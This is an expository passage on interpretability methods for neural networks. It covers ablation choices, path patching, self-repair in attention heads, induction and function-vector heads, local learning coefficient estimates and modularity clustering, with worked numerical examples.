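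The methods can disagree about real heads as well. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave Pythia-1B four examples of a numerical rule and asked it to label a fifth case A or B. The model was right 54.6% of the time. With zero ablation of eight heads that normally support the right answer, accuracy fell to 31.2%, well below a coin toss. With mean ablation of the same heads on the same prompts, it rose to 63.4%. (The model's average preference for the right answer fell under both methods, but by less than half as much under mean ablation.)

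Zero ablation can also fail the invariance test. GPT-2's value vectors include a learned constant, and because a head's attention shares add up to one, that constant always adds the same vector to the head's output. We could move this vector into the constant that the whole layer adds without changing the network's function. Zero ablating the head would then no longer remove the vector, but the effects of mean and resample ablation would stay the same.

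Mean ablation depends on the choice of reference texts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the study of sentences about John and Mary, averaged over sentences with three different names. An average over the original sentences would have kept whatever they share, including the fact that one name appears twice, which the model needs to solve the task.

### Tracing a route with path patching

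Ablating a head affects everything after it, so the result doesn't show which route the head's influence took. Path patching tests one route at a time. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on a second one with different names, then replaces the head's original output with its output from the second sentence, only in the input to one chosen later component. Unlike composition scores, which estimate such connections from the weights, path patching tests them on particular sentences.

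Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. When they patched the direct route from each head to the output, three heads stood out for supporting the right name. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it. They then patched the routes into the name movers' queries and found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They continued backwards in the same way and found the heads that detect the repetition.

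*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used path patching on a model that had picked up "off-by-one" addition from examples in which every answer is one too high. It identified six heads as the source of the extra one. When the researchers ablated these heads, the model gave the off-by-one answer 0% of the time and the ordinary sum 100% of the time. This is better evidence that the heads add the extra one than a drop in accuracy would be, because damage to almost any important part can make a model wrong. Here the model still added correctly and lost only the extra one.

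### Why a small effect does not prove a small role

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, made up for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer on its own. Removing one head doesn't change the behaviour, but removing both destroys it. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither has a role.

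In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for backups by measuring each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then ranking heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by ordinary single ablation (chance is 50%). When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was only about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The method requires a researcher to know the main heads already.

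Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested the heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete.

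It is less clear whether the backups are idle until something breaks. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like a backup switching on is often a counterweight, a later component that was already pushing against the earlier one. When a researcher removes the earlier component, the opposition disappears and the output recovers. In their model, a later component's contribution to the right answer is

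*E*(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the earlier signal on the scale above, "own" is what the later component contributes without that signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. With own = 1 and γ = −3, the contribution is −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. The component has followed the same rule throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the earlier signal, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between, which wouldn't happen if the components switched on suddenly. In the task about John and Mary, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those cases, but it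 comes from few tasks. The 81 components also included only those whose output favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity.

On either account, a small ablation effect shows that the model can do without a component, but the component may have been doing a lot before it was removed.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", which is called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of it. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) pointed to a different set of heads. Adding together these heads' average outputs on a task gives a "function vector" that can make the model perform the task without any examples.

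Yin and Steinhardt compared the two classes in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They identified function-vector heads by intervention:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace the head's output with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

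A head's function-vector score is the average rise over 37 tasks. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5–15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

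This relation probably distorted the results of earlier ablation studies, because removing the top induction heads also removed some heads that were good at both roles. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and removed function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially.

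Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure on models with more than 345 million parameters, the induction heads mattered more than the function-vector heads, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities.

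The classes are also linked in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell. No head changed in the opposite direction. Learning induction may help the model learn the later mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because they divide their attention. Yin and Steinhardt think the second explanation fits poorly with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads with low induction scores. But the first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

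The test on random tokens may miss part of the similarity. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* describes heads in GPT-J that attend to the example answers in a real prompt, much as an induction head might, but show no induction pattern on repeated sequences of random tokens.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the ablations on three models and found the same division of labour. The model that gained layers during training and the one that runs the same layers repeatedly both relied more on induction heads than the standard model did.

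Wang's 2026 experiments suggest that the function-vector class may include heads with opposite effects. Among heads that respond to the examples in the prompt, "writers" support the right answer and "cancellers" oppose it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In one combination, which used Pythia-410M, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 0.25 and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both left the log-odds almost unchanged, so testing only the whole group would have made it seem to have no effect. Wang selected these heads differently from Yin and Steinhardt, though, so the two studies may not describe quite the same class.

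### Do the labels hold on other inputs?

There is good evidence that a behavioural label holds only for the inputs a researcher tried, and that many heads have several roles. The induction heads that Wang and colleagues found pass the usual test on random tokens, but in the sentences about John and Mary their output mainly carries the position of the first "John", which later heads use to avoid attending to it. One group of Wang's cancellers also opposed the right answer on a number rule but supported it when the task was to give antonyms.

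*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of each of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads on ordinary text by the kind of operation it served. It excluded the attention that heads place on a few uninformative tokens when they have nothing to add. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention, and almost every head performed a mixture of operations. A head can therefore have a clear role on random repeats but use most of its attention for other operations on ordinary text.

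A head's role may also depend on which other heads are active. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) scores heads by whether they help or hinder a task, and repeats this from several random starting points. Across tasks, 84% of heads helped or hindered in at least one run. But on grammar and common-sense tasks, fewer than 5% of heads in most models helped in every run. Redundancy could explain this, since if two heads are interchangeable, one run may keep the first and another run the second.

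Some labels carry over to new inputs. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) ran the prefix-matching test on a model that handles both text and speech. Mostly the same heads scored highly on text tokens, speech tokens and a mixture of the two, though their scores varied. Wang's writers and cancellers kept their opposing effects whenever the experiment moved them from one family of number rules to the other.

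The search method can also make a model seem to use different connections for different inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to find the connections that five Pythia models use to copy a sequence, with separate searches for rare and common tokens. The searches found different connections, but those found only with one kind of token also worked for the other. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in most searches recovered at least 99% of the performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of token gave different results. The same tests did detect a real difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

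How widely a label applies depends on how broad it is. "Attends to the token after an earlier match" has held up on several kinds of repeated sequence, while whether "responsible for in-context learning" held up depended on which outcome researchers measured. The best check is to use the label to predict something new. In Wang and colleagues' account, GPT-2 Small finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, so it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They added a sentence that mentioned Mary, the right name, a second time, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence instead mentioned John, the name already repeated, the share was 0.4%.

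## Can the geometry of the loss tell kinds of component apart?

Ablation requires researchers to choose a replacement for the component, and the result can depend on that choice. They can instead leave the component in place, change its weights slightly in many random ways, and measure how much the loss rises. The local learning coefficient (LLC) quantifies this. When researchers tracked the LLC of every attention head in a small transformer during training, grouping the heads by their LLC curves gave nearly the same groups as labelling them by behaviour, though the evidence from larger models is weaker.

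### Measuring how many weights work almost as well

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by volume. Start with a network at a minimum of the loss, and collect all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within *t* of that minimum. As *t* shrinks, the volume *V*(*t*) of this set shrinks roughly as a power of *t*:

*V*(*t*) ≈ *c t*<sup>λ</sup>.

The exponent λ is the LLC. (The full formula sometimes has an extra factor involving log *t*, which changes much more slowly.) To find λ, halve *t* and see what happens to the volume:

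λ = −lim<sub>t→0</sub> log<sub>2</sub>[*V*(*t*/2) / *V*(*t*)].

Two networks with a single weight *w* show how this works. In both, the loss is lowest at *w* = 0.

| | Loss *w*² | Loss *w*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Values of *w* with loss below *t* | −*t*<sup>1/2</sup> to *t*<sup>1/2</sup> | −*t*<sup>1/4</sup> to *t*<sup>1/4</sup> |
| Length of this range at *t* = 0.0001 | 0.0200 | 0.2000 |
| Length at *t* = 0.00005 | 0.0141 | 0.1682 |
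| Second length divided by the first | 0.707 = 2<sup>−1/2</sup> | 0.841 = 2<sup>−1/4</sup> |
| LLC | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The second loss is flatter at the bottom, so more values of *w* are almost as good as the best one, and the LLC is lower. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. If a network has *d* weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, the LLC is *d*/2, so researchers can treat it as an effective parameter count. But the LLC isn't always the sum of separate contributions from each weight. The loss *w*<sub>1</sub>²*w*<sub>2</sub>⁴ has an LLC of only 1/4, because it is zero whenever either weight is zero.

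The LLC is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the gap between the loss and its minimum is halved. A component with a high LLC therefore needs precise weights, so researchers use the LLC to measure complexity.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Lau and colleagues tested the LLC as a complexity measure on the image classifier ResNet-18. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, all of which tend to lead to simpler solutions, lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on new images. The training loss couldn't show this difference because it fell to nearly zero in most runs.

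### Estimating the coefficient with noise

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. They use a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards their trained values *w*\*, and adds random noise. In the long run, the probability of visiting a setting *w* is approximately proportional to

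exp(−*n*β*L*(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²),

where *L* is the loss, *n*β sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and γ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate is

λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss of the samples − loss at *w*\*).

We can check this on the two one-weight networks, ignoring the pull. If *n*β = 30, the samples' average loss is 1/60 when the loss is *w*² and 1/120 when it is *w*⁴. Multiplying these by 30 gives 1/2 and 1/4, as before.

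### Does the LLC pass the invariance test?

The theoretical LLC passes this test, because Lau and colleagues proved that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, including rescaling a neuron or changing the axes inside a head. In the earlier example of *y* = *abx*, the total curvature is 4 at *a* = *b* = 1 and about 200 at *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1. The LLC is 1/2 at both points, because the loss rises quadratically in one direction and stays flat along a curve in the other.

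The estimator does not pass, because the pull depends on the raw distance between two sets of weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for a quadratic loss that shows the effect. In the notation above, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × *n*βμ / (*n*βμ + γ)

instead of the full ½. With *n*β = 30 and γ = 200, which are typical settings, the estimate for *y* = *abx* is 0.19 at the first point and 0.48 at the second, even though the function is the same. Rotations cause no such problem because they preserve distances, but symmetries that stretch some weights and shrink others do. A weaker pull would reduce the error, but it would also let the samples wander further from the trained network.

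### Sorting the heads of a two-layer model

To measure one component, researchers add noise only to its weights and hold the rest of the network fixed. This gives the weight-refined LLC. For the data-refined LLC, they instead compute the loss on a chosen dataset, such as computer code. They can also combine the two to measure how precisely a given dataset constrains a given head.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* introduced both refinements and applied them to a transformer with two layers of eight heads each, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters. The researchers first sorted the heads by behaviour, using attention scores to find the previous-token and induction heads. For the others, they mean-ablated each head, searched 100,000 samples of training text for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checked what kind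 of pattern each token completed.

| Type | Number of heads | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Attend to the token just before |
| Current-token | 1 | Attends almost entirely to the current token |
| Induction | 2 | Continue repeated sequences |
| Multigram | 11 | Help predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps |

Some multigram heads specialise further. One handles phrases such as "prevent … from", and another closes brackets and quotation marks.

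The researchers then plotted each head's weight-refined LLC over 50,000 training steps and used standard clustering algorithms to group curves that were close together or had similar shapes. The algorithms received no behavioural labels, but the groups largely matched the types. In layer 1, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. When the researchers allowed more groups, the two multigram heads that match opening and closing elements formed a separate group.

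The heads separated less cleanly in layer 0. With only two groups, the algorithms put one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. Unusually, this head had spread its attention over spaces before it became an ordinary multigram head during training.

With eight curves per layer, it is easy to find groups that look convincing, and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. A better test is whether the groups carry over to new networks. They trained three more models from different random starts and assigned each head to the closest group from the first model. Most heads went into the right group, but in one model a previous-token head went into the current-token group, and in another the current-token head didn't stand out.

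In layer 1, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower final LLCs than heads that had memorised many different sequences. Among the memorising heads, the LLC tended to rise with the number of sequences. We would expect this if a rule takes fewer bits to store than a long list, but the correlation is based on only a handful of heads.

The researchers say, though, that they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently from the final values without the full curves, so the method requires copies of the network saved throughout training. A head's LLC can fall as well as rise. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports that the LLC of small transformers trained on simple algorithms fell as their heads specialised.

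### Two induction heads with the same score

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (heads 6 and 7 of layer 1, counting from zero), ended training with nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text. When the researchers measured the loss on code, head 1:6 had a much higher LLC than 1:7. They therefore predicted that head 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition common in code.

To check this, they looked at the tokens whose loss rose most when they ablated each head. The examples for head 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters, while those for head 1:7 looked more like ordinary prose. This supports the prediction, but they only read examples and did not measure whether the model relies on one head more than the other for code.

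The curves on code also suggested that head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before head 1:6. The researchers tested this by ablating one head at a time and tracking Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. With head 1:7 removed, in-context learning appeared at about the time the curve for head 1:6 peaked. When they removed head 1:6 instead, it appeared at about the time the curve for head 1:7 peaked.

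### The multigram circuit

The researchers also used the data-refined LLC to look for heads that work together. A one-layer transformer can predict simple multigrams but can't combine heads from different layers, so they used one to generate the data. A head's LLC on this data should show how much the head encodes about simple multigrams.

Early in training, these curves resembled the ordinary ones. Later they fell below them, and the multigram heads in layer 0 had some of the largest relative drops. This was surprising because ablation had shown that those heads still mainly helped predict multigrams. The researchers suspected that the heads had stopped predicting simple multigrams on their own and had begun passing information to heads in layer 1, which used it to predict more complex ones. They tested this in three ways.

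1. They ablated head 0:7 at two points in training. At step 8,500, this mostly harmed the prediction of words such as "transient" and "transformation". At the end, it mostly harmed closing brackets, which head 1:5 also predicts.
2. They used path patching to replace the outputs of the layer 0 multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to head 1:5. The loss on nested brackets rose, and this effect appeared at about the time the curves had suggested. On brackets that weren't nested, the effect was small by the end of training.
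3. They computed the heads' composition scores for keys. The scores between the multigram heads of the two layers rose together at about the same time.

The path patching is good evidence that head 1:5 depends on the layer 0 heads when it closes nested brackets. The evidence for a wider circuit that includes the other layer 1 multigram heads is mostly composition scores, which the tests on GPT-2 Small showed can be a poor guide to which heads matter together.

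### Would curvature or ablation have worked as well?

The LLC takes many samples to estimate and depends on several settings, so an easier measurement would be useful if it gave the same groups. The researchers compared the LLC with the Hessian trace, the total curvature of the loss at the trained weights. The trace showed some of the same stages in training and partly separated the groups of heads, but its curves were noisier, and on code they were too noisy to interpret.

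This partial agreement is useful evidence because the two methods are unlikely to share the same errors. The trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimate uses first derivatives at many nearby points. In theory, the rank of the Hessian is more closely related to the LLC than the trace is, since half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC. But the researchers' estimates of the rank depended heavily on which curvatures they counted as zero, and they drew no conclusion from them.

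Resample ablation did better, ranking the heads at the end of training in almost the same order as the LLC with less computation. During training, head 1:6 and the current-token head stood out more clearly in the LLC curves, while the multigram head with the unusual history stood out more clearly in the ablation curves. The LLC therefore added some information, mostly about how the heads developed.

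Nobody can check the LLC estimates themselves in a transformer either, because the true values are unknown. Lau and colleagues found their estimator accurate for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions and whose true values mathematicians have worked out. The theory is less complete for networks with even one hidden layer of nonlinear neurons. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for an upper bound rather than an exact value.

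The definition also assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. For these reasons, the researchers who studied the two-layer model trust only the order of their estimates. If head A's estimate is higher than head B's, they expect its true value to be higher too.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume directly at a fixed tolerance instead of measuring how fast it shrinks, and needs far fewer samples than SGLD. Its method can also measure how much the network's predictions change instead of how much its loss rises, so the network doesn't have to be at a minimum.

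### A test in a model with a billion parameters

Ji and colleagues ran a larger test on Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers. They gave it strings of nested brackets and scored its predictions of closing brackets. Using ablation, path patching and other standard methods, they found 26 components that carry out the task. When they removed the directions in which these components record which brackets are still open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 58–63%. This gave them a well-tested set of functional labels to compare with the geometry.

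Ji and colleagues first found that SGLD, the usual sampling method, moved each weight by several times its typical size under standard settings. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this determined the samples almost entirely, so the estimate didn't reflect the shape of the loss. They avoided both problems by using only weight changes small enough to preserve the model's predictions. They ran this test only on Pythia-1B, so the test doesn't show that the results from the two-layer model have the same fault.

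At the end of training, the rank correlation between a component's estimated LLC and the effect of zero-ablating it was 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues hadn't identified a circuit for natural text, but a measure that worked for components in general should have correlated more strongly with the effect of ablation.

Curvature explained nearly all of the LLC estimate. In theory, the LLC has the advantage of distinguishing a loss that rises like *w*² from one that rises like *w*⁴, but at a typical setting the fourth-power part changed the estimate by only 0.03%. Within the region where predictions stay the same, the estimate is mostly a count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold.

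Ji and colleagues also followed every component through 154 saved copies of the model. A component's total curvature and its ablation effect tended to change together, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high (0.50) when they replaced the component's own ablation effect with the typical effect across the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend that all components shared, which doesn't help to tell them apart.

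The count of curved directions was more specific to each component. Changes in the count tracked changes in the ablation effect fairly well for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for the 26 inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues suggest that circuit components become more important by using the same directions more strongly, which leaves the count unchanged.

The best match (0.97) came from measuring how sharply the predictions change when a component's output grows or shrinks slightly. This measurement requires no replacement value, but it is close to a very small ablation, so the agreement is less surprising than it looks.

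Measuring components one at a time can also miss redundancy between them, as single ablations do. The eight heads in layer 0 of Pythia-1B can stand in for one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than their separate effects suggest. Changes in the sum of their curvatures tracked changes in the sum of their single ablation effects (0.71), but not changes in the effect of removing them together (0.03).

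### Which tokens does a head support?

A head's LLC is one number for a whole dataset. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, developed a more detailed measurement, the susceptibility, which describes how a head relates to a single token in its context. They add noise to the head's weights and compare two quantities: the rise in the overall loss, and the change in the loss on that token. The susceptibility is

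χ = −Cov(Δ*L*, ℓ − *L*),

where Δ*L* is the rise in the overall loss *L* when only the head's weights change, ℓ is the loss on the token, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

Suppose we try two random changes to a head and look at two tokens:

| | Overall loss | Loss on token A | Loss on token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
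| Second change | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

The change that damages the head more also makes token A much harder to predict. The susceptibility for A is −0.02, which suggests that the head normally helps the network predict A. The same change makes token B easier to predict, so its susceptibility is +0.02, which suggests that the head normally makes B harder to predict. The actual estimator also uses samples in which the whole network's weights change. Apart from a constant factor, the susceptibility is approximately the rate at which the head's LLC would change if the token became more common in the data.

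Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same two-layer model and looked for the main patterns of variation across heads and tokens. The strongest pattern was the same for every head and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second had one sign for the heads in the induction circuit (the induction, previous-token and current-token heads) and the opposite sign for all the others. It separated the two groups in all four training runs, without any behavioural labels. But it accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in layer 0 and 0.4% in layer 1, so someone who didn't already know about induction heads might have ignored it.

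The susceptibilities barely correlated with the change in each token's loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means ablation doesn't confirm the label "supports" or "works against" for individual tokens.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed these measurements through training. They measured 16 susceptibilities for each token, one per head, and used UMAP to plot tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that continue a repeated sequence moved away from the rest.

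The drawings also contained a new structure, a "fin" made of spaces and line breaks. Tokens that followed longer runs of spaces tended to lie further out along it, which suggests that the model counts spaces. No small set of heads seems to be responsible, and the researchers have not worked out how the counting happens. UMAP can distort distances, and the fin may be prominent partly because this model's tokeniser produces many separate spaces.

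Later work moved to larger models but sorted tokens rather than components. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 groups, such as words that start a sentence or brackets in mathematical functions. Half of the groups matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in the larger Pythia-70M. Tokens from the same group also stayed clustered when measured in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These results are good evidence that the groups reflect real patterns in how the models respond to text, but they don't show which heads handle each pattern.

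The cost grows with the number of components, because each one needs its own set of samples. Baker and colleagues paid about $2,000 to measure all 384 heads of Pythia-410M at one point in training, and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. They doubt that the simple analysis that revealed the induction circuit in the small model will be enough in larger ones.

*Patterning* (2026) tested the method by changing the training data. The researchers used the second pattern, associated with the induction circuit, to decide which examples a small language model should see more or less often. The circuit formed earlier or later than usual, depending on the direction of the change. They also trained networks to check whether parentheses balance, a task that the networks can solve with two different algorithms. They could select which algorithm a network learned by choosing training data that favoured that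 algorithm's LLC.

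## Does a difference in form imply a difference in function?

A difference in form does not reliably imply a difference in function, or the reverse. Groups of neurons that are separate in the weights only sometimes have different roles, and two networks that produce the same image can work differently inside. Grouping attention heads by their LLC curves did give nearly the same groups as sorting them by behaviour, but that was in one small transformer design. Most of the direct tests also come from small networks, where researchers can control the form or check every possible explanation.

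### Splitting a network into clusters

If a network had separate parts for separate jobs, we might expect strong connections within each part and weak ones between parts. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for such parts in image classifiers using only the weights. They treated the network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each weight is a line between two neurons. A line's strength is the absolute value of its weight.

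They then looked for a division into clusters with a low normalised cut, or n-cut. The n-cut is calculated by dividing the total strength of the lines that leave each cluster by the total strength of all the lines attached to that cluster's neurons, then adding up these fractions.

Suppose neurons A and C feed neurons B and D in the next layer. The weights are 3 from A to B, 3 from C to D, and 1 from C to B.

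- If we group A with B and C with D, each pair has a total strength of 7, because the inner line counts at both ends. Only 1 leaves each pair, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29.
- If we group the neurons by layer instead, every line crosses between the groups and the n-cut is 1 + 1 = 2.

Nobody can try every division of a large network, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method called spectral clustering. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of their paper, describes the steps. To find *k* clusters, the method computes *k* eigenvectors of a matrix built from the line strengths. Each eigenvector has one number per neuron, so together they give every neuron *k* coordinates. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

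Any uneven set of weights will have some divisions that look better than others. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. In one test, they trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify digits, then pruned 90% of the weights. The networks had an average n-cut of 7.14 when split into ten clusters, compared with 7.40 for the shuffled copies. With dropout during training, the figures were 6.69 and 7.42. Each of these 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies.

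The difference is reliable but small. The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is roughly the share of connection strength that crosses a cluster boundary. That share was 71% without dropout and 67% with it, compared with 74% after shuffling, so the clusters are far from separate.

The results also varied with architecture and training. All the large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but mid-sized classifiers usually weren't unless they were trained with both dropout and pruning. The n-cut fails the invariance test because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the strengths of its connections without changing the network's function.

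### Do the clusters have different roles?

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such clusters matter to the network's function. The researchers first divided each cluster by layer, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. They then compared each group on two properties with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

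Importance is the fall in accuracy when a group of neurons is removed. Coherence is how far the group's neurons respond to related features of the input. One test of coherence was to generate an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite all the neurons in a group, they probably detect related things. Another test was whether removing the group reduced accuracy more for some classes of image than for others.

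The table shows the importance results for clustering whole networks by their weights. A value above 0.98 in the middle column means that more groups than expected rank near the top for importance. The last column compares the typical group with random ones on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means equally important.

| Network and images | Excess of highly important groups | Importance of the typical group |
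|---|---|---|
| Plain network, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

In three of the five networks, the clustering found some unusually important groups even though its typical group was less important than a random one. Filan (2024) likewise concludes that some, but not all, of the groups the method finds are important and coherent, in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a thesis that includes this work.

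The clusters were usually more coherent than random groups on the image test. But removing a cluster tended to affect the classes more evenly than removing a random group did, so there was no sign that any cluster specialized in a single class, such as cats or trucks.

Hod and colleagues also clustered neurons by how their activations varied together, and found no clear advantage over clustering by weights. This is fairly good evidence that the weights alone contain some information about function. But the method can't show what subtask a group of neurons performs or how the groups work together, so Hod and colleagues recommend it for finding groups worth studying.

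### How much separation produces specialisation?

One can build a network from two modules and see whether they come to perform different functions, instead of looking for modules in a trained network. Béna and Goodman (2021) did this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, using two modules of 100 neurons each. Every neuron could connect to every other neuron in its own module, but only a chosen fraction *p* of the possible connections between modules existed.

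Each module saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore process only its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even. It is hard to think of a task that would be easier to divide.

They measured structural separation with *Q*, a standard score from network science that compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. For this design,

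*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*)),

which is 0 when the modules are fully connected and 0.5 when they are completely separate.

To measure functional specialisation, they compared a module's relation to its own digit, *M*<sub>own</sub>, with its relation to the other module's digit, *M*<sub>other</sub>:

specialisation = (*M*<sub>own</sub> − *M*<sub>other</sub>) / (*M*<sub>own</sub> + *M*<sub>other</sub>).

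A module that identified its own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time would score 0.5. They obtained *M* in three ways. First, they retrained a small readout to identify each digit from the module's output. Second, they searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best supported identifying a digit, and counted how many were in the module. Third, they checked how similar the module's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed.

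| Connections in each direction | *p* | *Q* | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | Little or none |
| About 1,800 | 0.18 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| About 1,100 | 0.11 | 0.40 | Starts to rise substantially on the weight-search measure |
| About 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 | Starts to rise on the other two measures |

At *Q* = 0.35, more than 80% of the possible connections between the modules were missing, but the modules had hardly specialised. Someone who saw only the wiring diagram would probably have expected them to be specialised.

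In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) repeated the test with modules of 25 neurons and again found only weak specialisation at *Q* above 0.4. Modules specialised more when they had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them. If both modules could see both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and specialisation appeared when one module was too small to recognise both digits alone. Specialisation weakened when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then predicted the other.

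The modules' roles also changed while the network was running. When the modules had many connections between them, they became less specialised as soon as they began to communicate. When only one digit was visible, both modules started to specialise in it. A label such as "the module for the left digit" might therefore be accurate at only some steps.

This is strong evidence that moderate separation isn't enough to produce specialisation, at least in networks with spare capacity. The exact threshold may not apply to other tasks, since these modules needed to exchange so little information. *Q* also counts connections regardless of their strength, so a few strong connections count for less than many weak ones. Other researchers are still looking for ways to train specialised modules, as in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026).

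### One picture, two very different networks

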